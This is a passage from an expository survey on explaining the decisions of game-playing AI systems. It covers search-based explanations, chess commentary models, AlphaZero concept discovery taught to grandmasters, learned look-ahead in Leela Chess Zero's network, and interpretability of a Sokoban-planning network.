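The 500 new games give the user a good reason to think that A was the better move, but they came after the decision, so they can't have caused it. Four lost games and a selection rule that then sent the program elsewhere caused the decision. In the terms used for the queen capture, the new games justify the choice of A but are not part of its causal explanation.

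The difference matters most if the new games turn out the other way. If C wins 70% of them, the explanation should say that the search overlooked C and probably made a mistake. An explanation that draws on the enlarged tree without saying which evidence came later could make the decision look better informed than it was, or give a reason that contradicts it. To avoid this, the system can keep the original counts separate and say, for example, "The program tried C only four times and lost each time. Later simulations suggest that it wins about 30% of games." Lu and colleagues don't list any such distinction among the facts that their language model receives.

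Rerunning a decision under changed conditions can provide evidence about its cause. One could run the search again from the start but force the program to try C at least 100 times. If it now chooses C, the early neglect of C made the difference. This is an intervention like those researchers perform on neural networks. Rerunning the original search with different random numbers would also help, since a choice that changes from run to run was partly luck. Extra simulations from C alone don't provide this evidence, because C never competes with A for visits.

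More simulations also don't always give a better answer. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes a family of artificial games in which UCT makes worse decisions the further it searches. If C loses to a single precise reply, 500 games may not be enough to find that reply. Qian and colleagues deal with such traps during the search by adding short minimax searches to the simulated games. The results of these short searches are available when the program decides, so an explanation can cite them as part of the cause.

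### Chess commentary and the value of each piece

Other systems explain a chess move or position without describing a search tree. Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, generate comments on a given move from concepts such as king safety and passed pawns. They measure how strongly each concept is present in a chess network's activations before and after the move (the next section explains how researchers extract concepts). They then give the concepts that changed most and an engine's evaluation to a language model, GPT-4o, which writes the comment.

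Five strong amateur players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for correctness was 0.36 for GPT-4o alone, 0.43 with the engine's evaluation and 0.60 with the concepts as well. Human-written comments from an online chess forum averaged 0.62. The concepts mainly prevented simple errors. The share of comments that mentioned illegal moves or nonexistent pieces fell from 46% to 20%, but the share that misjudged a long-term advantage stayed at 28%.

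These comments leave out most of what a player would need to act on them, such as the opponent's replies and the solver's alternatives. Kim and colleagues also had raters judge the comments instead of testing whether anyone played better with them, and the concept names in the experiment with o3 suggest that players might not. A very specific concept can help, however. When Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o that a position contained a checkmate in one move, it solved 74% of such puzzles, up from 56%. Also, a concept that changed when the piece moved didn't necessarily make the network prefer the move.

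Spinnato's *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) divides an engine's evaluation among the pieces on the board. The method removes pieces in many combinations, and the engine estimates the probability that White wins from each resulting position. A piece's value is the change in this probability when the piece is added, averaged over all combinations. In one even position, White has two rooks and Black has a queen. Each rook gets +0.28 and the queen gets −0.56, so the values cancel out.

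The queen's value of −0.56 combines its effect in this position with its effect on boards where one or both of the rooks are missing. Removing only the queen raises White's chances from 50% to 99.7%, a change of 0.497. Spinnato warns that such values don't show what would happen if a piece left the actual board. The king can't have a value, because engines can't evaluate a position without one. In a famous game between Khismatullin and Eljanov, the best move was a quiet king move, so the method gives no value to the piece that matters most. The number of combinations doubles with each piece, which limits the exact calculation to about 14 pieces besides the kings. Above all, the values explain why the engine rates a position as it does but contain no moves, so they don't explain why it chose one move over another.

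*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a system that puts the move, the expected line and the alternatives into one text. It connects a small language model to the network of a strong engine, Leela Chess Zero. In each round of training, the model wrote explanations of the positions after its three most promising moves. A second language model merged these into one explanation of the original position, including why one move is best and what is wrong with the others. A filter based on Stockfish removed the merged texts that led to worse moves, and the first model learned from the rest.

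After seven rounds the model, called QUEEN, had an estimated Lichess rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the site. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move was sound 92% of the time, and its whole predicted line was free of mistakes 69% of the time. Its prose is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for the correct use of chess concepts and gave itself 3.61, though it plays far worse, with a rating of 2071. This comparison may be biased, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that their training can pass on false claims about forks, pins and other patterns from one round to the next.

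QUEEN doesn't simply copy the engine network's preferred move and add a justification afterward. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, it chose a different move from the network 54% of the time. This doesn't show whether the reasons in its text led it to the move it chose. To find out, one would have to change the reasons and see whether the move changes.

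## Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas through examples

A chess coach who can't put an idea into words can still teach it by showing positions in which it works. Researchers at Google DeepMind used this approach to try to teach four of the world's strongest players ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. If the players learned something, people can learn a machine's reasons without a written explanation, though the researchers still had to decide which positions to show and how to tell whether they helped.

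### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps statistics on the moves it tries. The network outputs a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 and 1 for the expected result of the game (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). The search uses the probabilities to choose which moves to explore, and the expected result to evaluate the positions it reaches.

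AlphaZero's network started with random weights and was trained only on games AlphaZero played against itself. Training adjusted the weights so that the network better predicted which moves the search would favor and who would win. The trained network's initial estimate of a move therefore depends on what many earlier searches found, but training doesn't store the lines those searches examined. Someone who read the entire search behind one move would still be missing that part of the reason for it.

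AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, made the most famous unexplained move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move, now known as move 37, surprised both Lee and the commentators. The professional player Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said that it "goes against all conventional teaching". *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) reports that AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. That figure shows how unusual the move was, but Lee could not use it in another game.

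### Human concepts in the network

AlphaZero's reasons are partly familiar to chess players. McGrath and colleagues trained probes to detect human concepts in its activations, using parts of Stockfish's older hand-written evaluation function and 116 concepts of their own. The probes could detect many of these accurately, such as whether a player is in check. The team also worked out how much each piece contributes to the network's expected result, and the values were close to those beginners learn.

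But a readable concept may play no part in the choice. One Stockfish concept, imbalance, was readable in the network's early layers but not at the end of its main body, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues also looked for patterns without starting from human concepts, and couldn't explain most of those they found in the later layers.

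Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes for six strategic concepts were up to 85% accurate in early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the later layers represent chess in an "alien" way. Another possibility is that the network has already used these concepts by then, and layers close to the output need only what bears on the move.

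Some choices may have no chess reason. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' replies to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two networks gave a knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a similar probability to a pawn move. Many experts consider the moves equally good. A coach could justify either one, but chance differences between training runs seem to explain why a network prefers one to the other.

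### Finding a concept that has no name

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people might not have. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which the final version and a slightly weaker one favored different moves, because these positions probably involve something AlphaZero learned late.

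In each position, they compared the line that the search preferred with lines that it rejected, and recorded the network's activations along each. They then looked for a list of weights, v, with one weight per activation, that solves this problem:

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those at the same point of a rejected line. The product v·z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Minimizing the sum of the weights' sizes pushes most of them to zero, so that v depends on few activations. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the computation presumably also requires some minimum difference.)

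Suppose a layer has only three activations. At one step they are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 4) in the rejected one, and at the next step they are (3, 4, 6) and (0, 2, 2). The first activation is the same in both lines at the first step, and the third is lower in the preferred line at one step and higher at the other. The second is higher in the preferred line both times, so v = (0, 1, 0) satisfies the inequality. Schut and colleagues call such a v a concept. If a preferred line avoids something instead of increasing it, they reverse the inequality.

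Schut and colleagues mainly used a layer with 16,384 activations. With that many activations and only a few comparisons, it's easy to find weights that separate the lines by chance. They also accept that many of their vectors apply to a single position or capture something players already know. They therefore filtered the vectors in two ways.

First, a concept had to be teachable to another network. The researchers found other positions in which the same v separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They used some of these positions to train a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves there, and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more when tested on random positions, so part of the benefit wasn't specific to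 the concept. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

Second, the concept had to be new. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each v from patterns in the network's activations, separately for grandmaster games and for AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%. This tests how AlphaZero's network represents human games, so a concept could pass even if some grandmaster had long known the idea.

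### The study with four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts through puzzles, four per concept at each stage, without being given the concepts' names or descriptions. They first spent two hours choosing moves and writing down their thoughts. They then had an hour to study AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and two more hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. These details come from an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

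| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

In the 2025 version, the fourth player's last stage has only 15 puzzles, which makes the final score 47%. With either count, the smallest of the four improvements is one puzzle.

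### One bishop move, several reasons

In one puzzle from the first stage, a grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop to g5 (9.Bg5), which provokes Black to attack it by moving a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, and the position is the same as the grandmaster's except that Black's pawn is one square further forward.

Whether Black's pawn is on h6 or h7 can decide the game. In one continuation, Black castles, the players exchange pieces on d4, and White's queen ends up there. Black moves a knight out of the way so that a bishop attacks the queen. White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six by the usual count. This sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but it loses if the pawn is still on h7.

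The general idea can be stated in three words, "provoking a weakness", and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that human players already know it. A player can use it to decide what to consider, but in many positions the same maneuver would achieve nothing. Only the concrete moves show that it works in this position, and the line with the sacrifice covers just one of Black's defenses. In AlphaZero's main line, Black exchanges knights first, the sacrifice never happens, and White is slightly better.

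After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster gave different reasons for 9.Bg5. With the pawn on h6, a planned advance of Black's f-pawn works less well, and White's g-pawn has a target. These reasons and the queen sacrifice all help to justify the move, but Schut and colleagues didn't test which of them, if any, led AlphaZero to choose it. One could rerun the search with the sacrifice ruled out to see whether AlphaZero still picks 9.Bg5.

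The concept itself is even harder to describe. Another puzzle for the same concept has a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, which prepares to push a pawn in front of White's king. The same v fits both positions, but Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two have in common. They describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, a description that would also fit a great many grandmaster games.

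They also looked for human concepts that tend to occur in the same positions, and the strongest links were to "space" and "recapture". But 29% of all possible pairs of concepts were linked, so a link doesn't narrow things down much. Such general names may not help a player much anyway, since naming the relevant concepts didn't help o3 solve puzzles.

Even so, the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterward. One solution was a bishop move that tied a black rook to defending a pawn before White began to play on the other side of the board.

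### A concept that one grandmaster didn't learn

Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. In the first stage, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a kingside pawn advance. After seeing the lines, the player described the idea well: White is a pawn down, but Black has no active moves and White is in no hurry. The player had missed one detail, a queen move that supports the attack.

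In a new puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the other side of the board instead of trying to win back material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's line, the pawn then advances twice more, which weakens Black's pawns and leaves the rook badly placed. The grandmaster could explain the idea in one position but misjudged whether it worked in this one, and Schut and colleagues conclude that the player didn't learn the concept.

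*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on Lichess, suggests that grandmasters may often know an idea and see it in the position, but reject it because they miss a critical move further on. If so, they lack AlphaZero's ability to calculate, which a few examples can't teach them. Schut and colleagues' observations partly support this, since players in the last stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

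### Other explanations for the gains

The 2025 paper reports that players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. It gives the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to be correct. Because gains come in whole puzzles, eight increases, three ties and two decreases with a net gain of 11 puzzles have a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than about seven, which is still some evidence of improvement but much weaker.

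It's also unclear what caused the improvement. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two stages at random, which is fair on average, but with four puzzles per concept, one set can easily be harder than the other. The players may also have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they already look for such moves.

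A control group could have distinguished between these explanations. The student networks had one, because some of them learned from random positions, but every grandmaster studied the concepts that would appear in the final test. A second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before the final test. If they had improved just as much, studying the concepts would have made no difference.

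Schut and colleagues also counted a puzzle as solved only if the player found AlphaZero's move, but they didn't require that move to be clearly better than the alternatives. In one drawn position, AlphaZero trades pawns to force the draw at once. The grandmaster objected that other moves also draw and give the opponent a chance to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". The objection is probably right against a human opponent, but any other move counted as a mistake in the study.

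### Imitation and understanding

A player could match AlphaZero's moves without understanding them. Schut and colleagues partly guarded against this by marking a correct move as wrong if the player's notes gave incorrect reasoning. Their filter for teachable concepts had no such safeguard, because training rewarded the student network only for matching AlphaZero's move probabilities.

A better test of understanding would include positions where the idea looks tempting but fails. Someone who understands why 9.Bg5 works should play it when the pawn on h6 matters and not otherwise. Every test puzzle in the study was an example of a concept the player had just studied, so a player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would have had an advantage.

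Evidence from Go covers many more players. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players with access to a strong AI program improved, while players in the Korean Army, who had no access, didn't improve significantly. The grandmaster study lacks this kind of comparison, although the Go experiment tests access to a program and not the teaching of a particular concept. Copying could explain some of the improvement. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people's moves have matched the machine's much more often since 2017, when such a program became public, and suggests that players may be copying its solutions. But *Computers and chess masters* also cites a finding that, after these programs appeared, decisions that were more novel tended to be better, which is harder to explain by copying alone.

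### A later attempt to put the ideas into words

Press and Golubev looked for reusable ideas that do have a description. In their method, BinProp, a language model proposes yes-or-no properties of a position, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material, and writes each as a short program. BinProp keeps a property if it is true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. To explain a move, it picks the properties that best distinguish positions reached after that move from positions reached after a weaker one.

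They then checked whether the chosen properties still separated good positions from bad ones in new examples. Some of the new positions came after the good move and a later mistake that threw away the advantage. These exposed accidental differences. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" had separated the two groups, but it was also true after a later mistake, so it couldn't be why the player had the advantage.

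A property's score was its lowest accuracy on any group of new positions. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proposed properties directly for each move, they scored 3.1% on average. With BinProp the average was 29.6%, the highest of the eight models tested, so even the best set often failed in new positions. Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones and preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices. The margin of error runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no real preference.

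BinProp uses the engine's moves and scores but never examines its activations, so the properties it produces are justifications. Press and Golubev say they don't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning. They also asked players only which explanation was better, so we don't know whether reading these properties would help anyone find a move like 9.Bg5.

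## Search that neural networks learn to do internally

An engine that uses Monte Carlo tree search stores visit counts, which another program can turn into an explanation. With the search switched off, the engine's neural network still picks a move, in one pass from input to output, but it leaves no search tree. The network can play well without the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Lichess bot reached ratings above 2600 using only the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero.

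The network might choose good moves using a huge collection of rules of thumb about the current position, for example that knight forks tend to be good. Or its layers might work out what happens after a move, although nobody programmed them to. Either is plausible, because the network was trained to reproduce in one pass what a full search would prefer. An explanation such as "the sacrifice forces mate in two" may justify the move in both cases, but it can be part of the cause only if the network worked out what follows the sacrifice. There is no search tree to read, so researchers have to use probes and interventions to find out which method the network uses.

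### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

Leela's policy network is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, and attention carries information between the squares. The score of a move depends only on the final lists for two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

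They looked for it in positions that are hard to judge at a glance. Starting with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those in which Leela's network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black can only take it with a pawn, and White then gives mate with a rook on h4. (Jenner and colleagues call each ply a move, so the rook move is the third move, and the same numbering applies below.)

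A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy from only the network's activations for the starting position. Because a probe can solve part of a task by itself, the researchers also trained probes on a copy of the network with random weights, and these reached only 15%.

To test whether the network uses this information, they made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a pawn, that spoiled the solution but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela's network on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the right move loses probability, the original activations contained something that supported it. Researchers call this activation patching. Jenner and colleagues measured the loss in log odds:

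log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square cut the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they set aside the two landing squares and the altered square, and took the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle. Its average effect was 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. In the example, the third move's square is h4, where the rook has yet to arrive.

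Jenner and colleagues also traced part of the route this information takes. In layer 12, one attention component, called a head, often carries it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. This connection is one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, and setting it to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information away from its landing square. This cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move. In the example, such a block would hide what the rook attacks once it is on h4.

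A move can remain the network's first choice after a large fall in log odds, though. A fall of 1.88, for example, lowers a move's probability from 90% to 58%. The experiments show that information about a later move contributes to the choice in these puzzles, but not that the network would usually choose differently without it.

The puzzles are also unusual. In 83% of them, up from 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that look-ahead decides ordinary moves. They also followed only one line per puzzle, so they couldn't say whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

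*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer lines and alternative lines in the same network. Probes could still detect the landing square of the fifth move, but for the seventh they did only somewhat better than probes of a random network. To study alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disturbing the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the lines compete and their later moves affect the choice.

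The results depended on the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and mate follows, while another head was more active in longer lines without a mate. Cruz also concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. "It looks seven moves ahead" is therefore a poor summary, because it is barely true in some positions and may be false in most.

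### Forgotten puzzles

A network's look-ahead can work without determining its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) use a method called the logit lens to see which move Leela's network would choose if the layers after a certain point contributed nothing. In one puzzle that the network solves, early layers favor captures, layer 9 favors checks and layer 12 favors a quiet rook move. The correct move, a knight sacrifice, ranks first only at the end.

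In many other puzzles, the right move ranked first at some layer but fell below another move at a later one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept only puzzles in which the network would probably find the rest of the solution if given the first move.

The network may get these positions wrong because its look-ahead fails, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of the puzzles, the single connection in layer 12 mattered more than the head's other 4,095 combined. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the network gave the right move a probability of only 5.8%, and cutting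 the connection lowered it to 1.0%, so look-ahead was supporting the right move but something else outweighed it.

A middle layer may also pick the right move for a shallow reason, since most of the solutions are checks or captures, which some layers favor anyway. A stricter test used only forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move was still ranked first just before the last layer. In 29.9% of these, cutting the one connection meant the move was no longer ranked first, so in at least those cases look-ahead had put it there. In the others, the information may have taken other routes, or the move may have had other support.

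In 87.3% of the puzzles where the network drops the right move, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The network also has a separate output that predicts the result of the game. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that output rates the position after the right move higher than the position after the chosen move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network was biased toward safe play, which would be sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they added a fixed pattern to the activations in layer 13 that made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They calculated the pattern from ordinary positions and tuned its strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Adding the pattern recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. In the general set, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.5%,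 with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random patterns of the same kind had much less effect.

However, steering does more than restore dropped solutions. In the general set, it recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that roughly 240 of the 519 gained puzzles came from the second group. Steering seems to make the network more aggressive in general, which helps with puzzles because their solutions are usually aggressive. Sandmann and colleagues found that a simple preference for captures, checks and sacrifices explains only part of the effect. The evidence for a safety preference is still good, but nobody knows how the network implements it. Much of the change happens in the last step of the last layer, since the network still solves 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles just before it.

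The fault could have lain in the training goal, because Leela's network learns to predict the result of a search and not to solve puzzles. But when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the training data, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move. Had these positions come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The same applies in actual play, where search soon corrects the network:

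| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten puzzles solved, full network | Forgotten puzzles solved, without the last layer's effect on the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The full network scores 0% on forgotten puzzles by definition, because a forgotten puzzle is one it gets wrong. The last layer also helps with some puzzles, since the version without its effect solves only 76.7% of those that the full network solves without search.

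Suppose a network's look-ahead favors a sacrifice, but a learned preference for safe play outweighs it near the end of the computation, so the network makes a quiet move. Citing that preference explains the move and is as short as saying "it looked ahead," which is true but doesn't explain why the network didn't play the sacrifice. Like the rule that makes a crude program's queen capture a defended pawn, this explanation gives a cause without justifying the move.

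### Three candidate moves and a stray pawn

These results are averages over thousands of puzzles. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to trace what happens in a single position, using a newer Leela network called BT4. They trained substitutes for its attention and feed-forward steps. Like a crosscoder, these substitutes express each result as a combination of a few features. They then removed features one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the probability of a given move. They call the features with the largest effects, and the links between them, the move's reasoning pathway.

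In their main example, White can give mate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It prefers a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%, and gives 26.1% to a different queen capture. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 supports the queen, and because a black knight on g7 stands between Black's rook on f7 and the pawn on h7. Lin and colleagues found features that correspond to both facts, and changed them:

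| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links that carry the bishop's control of h7 | 23.4% |
| Reverse the features that carry it | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for the rook's protection onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn itself from the board | 91.7% |

The small effect of cutting the links suggests that other features carry the same information. Reversing the features has a large effect, but it puts the network in a state that may never arise in normal play, so it is weaker evidence about how the network chose this move.

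The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, yet without it the network would almost certainly have played the right move. Lin and colleagues infer that the network gives too much weight to certain defensive considerations. For example, removing the pawn's feature weakens a later feature connected with queen exchanges, as if White's queen had lost its protection and needed to move. But changing that later feature directly raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 percentage points, while the pawn's feature accounts for about 62. They have shown convincingly that the pawn makes the network less likely to play the move, but they haven't explained most of the reason why.

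Any explanation in words also depends on the labels people give the features. Lin and colleagues tested some of their labels against rules about the board. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the label, and recall is the share of cases that fit the label in which the feature is active.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's rook protects squares along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
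| Own bishop's moves | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Opponent's queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Low recall may mean that a feature stands for a narrower pattern than its label describes. The label for mate threats is also wrong in a third of cases, so a sentence built from such labels would be more reliable about where the pieces are than about what they threaten. The features are still much easier to interpret than the network's individual neurons. On a scale from 1 to 5, three chess players rated the consistency of the feed-forward features at 4.15 on average and the neurons at 2.05.

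Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves in many positions. The average overlap corresponds to about 13 shared features, but only about three when the network clearly preferred one. An explanation of why the network chose one move over the other would therefore have to cover two largely separate computations.

The layers that carry out a computation can also change with the input. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes the player's rating as an input. When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights, the attention heads that mattered for a knight fork were on average 0.88 layers deeper. A diagram of the computation at one rating could therefore be misleading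 for another.

### How a network plans in Sokoban

Researchers have a much fuller account of a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network has 1.29 million parameters and learned by trial and error on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. It runs its three layers three times before each move and, being recurrent, carries activations over from one move to the next.

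Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained probes that predicted how the boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The player sometimes walks in circles near the start of a level, and the plan that the probes read out changed 60% faster during these walks than at other times. This suggests that the walks give the network more time to compute. When the researchers changed the training to penalize standing still less than walking, the player replaced some of the circling with standing still, and the total number of steps spent on the two stayed the same.

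In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found the plan without probes, directly in the network's 96 channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds to the board, and they call 59 of them path channels. A high value on a square in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will move down at some point. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, two squares have high values in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

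By examining the weights that connect the channels, they worked out how the network builds a plan:

1. It marks squares next to the boxes and the targets as the beginnings of paths.
2. It extends the paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Continuing straight gets more weight than turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend paths also carry these values back along a dead end, which erases it and lets another path emerge.
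4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Other channels then convert the plan for the boxes into steps for the player and select the next step. A separate set of long-term channels stores later pushes across the same square, so they don't interfere with the first push.

In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes appear in the network at first, but the "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel, so the first route soon suppresses the second. With the connections between the two directions cut, both routes stayed active. The box therefore goes down first because of a small difference between weights, which has nothing to do with the level.

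### Interventions on the Sokoban planner

A description like this could fit the pictures and still be wrong, so Taufeeque and colleagues tested it by erasing what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and checking how many levels the network could still solve. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Part of the difference might have come from the larger number of path channels, so they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The path channels hold most of the long-term plan, but the others also contribute.

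In a second test, they changed activations to make the player take a different action from the one the network had selected. Over 10,000 moves, they counted how often at least one such change worked:

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
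| Path channels for the player | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for the player | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least surprising, because they belong to channels that come just before the output. The score for the boxes is more informative, since it shows that editing the plan changes what the player does. The player's own path channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves when it was pushing one.

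The last row shows why prediction isn't enough. In the 2024 study, the probe for the player's direction scored 72.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, but using it to change the activations rarely changed the player's action. According to the 2025 paper, this was because the probes had also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

A third test concerned step 3 of the algorithm, which erases dead ends. In one level, the researchers made the negative values near a wall positive, and the plan went straight through the wall. They repeated this in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade. The change preserved that part in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% of cases in the short-term ones. They think that negative values in the short-term channels have other functions too, such as suppressing a competing direction. So the description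 of step 3 is right for distant plans but incomplete for immediate ones.

The account also helped the researchers make the network solve a level it had failed. The network can solve one 20 × 20 level, four times the area of those it trained on, but not a 40 × 40 version. (For levels this large, the researchers replace the network's output stage, which fits only 10 × 10 boards, with a small probe.) It fails on the larger version because the activations in its path channels fade as a path gets longer, so the two ends of the path never meet. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 sustained the activations along long paths, and the network solved the level. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows that the plan gets stuck in a loop with 1.4.

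The explanation led to a repair far outside the conditions of training, which is impressive. But the repair scaled all the weights of this kind, and scaling only those of the path channels didn't work as well. If the path channels fully explained the behavior, scaling their weights alone should have been enough.

### What a short description predicts

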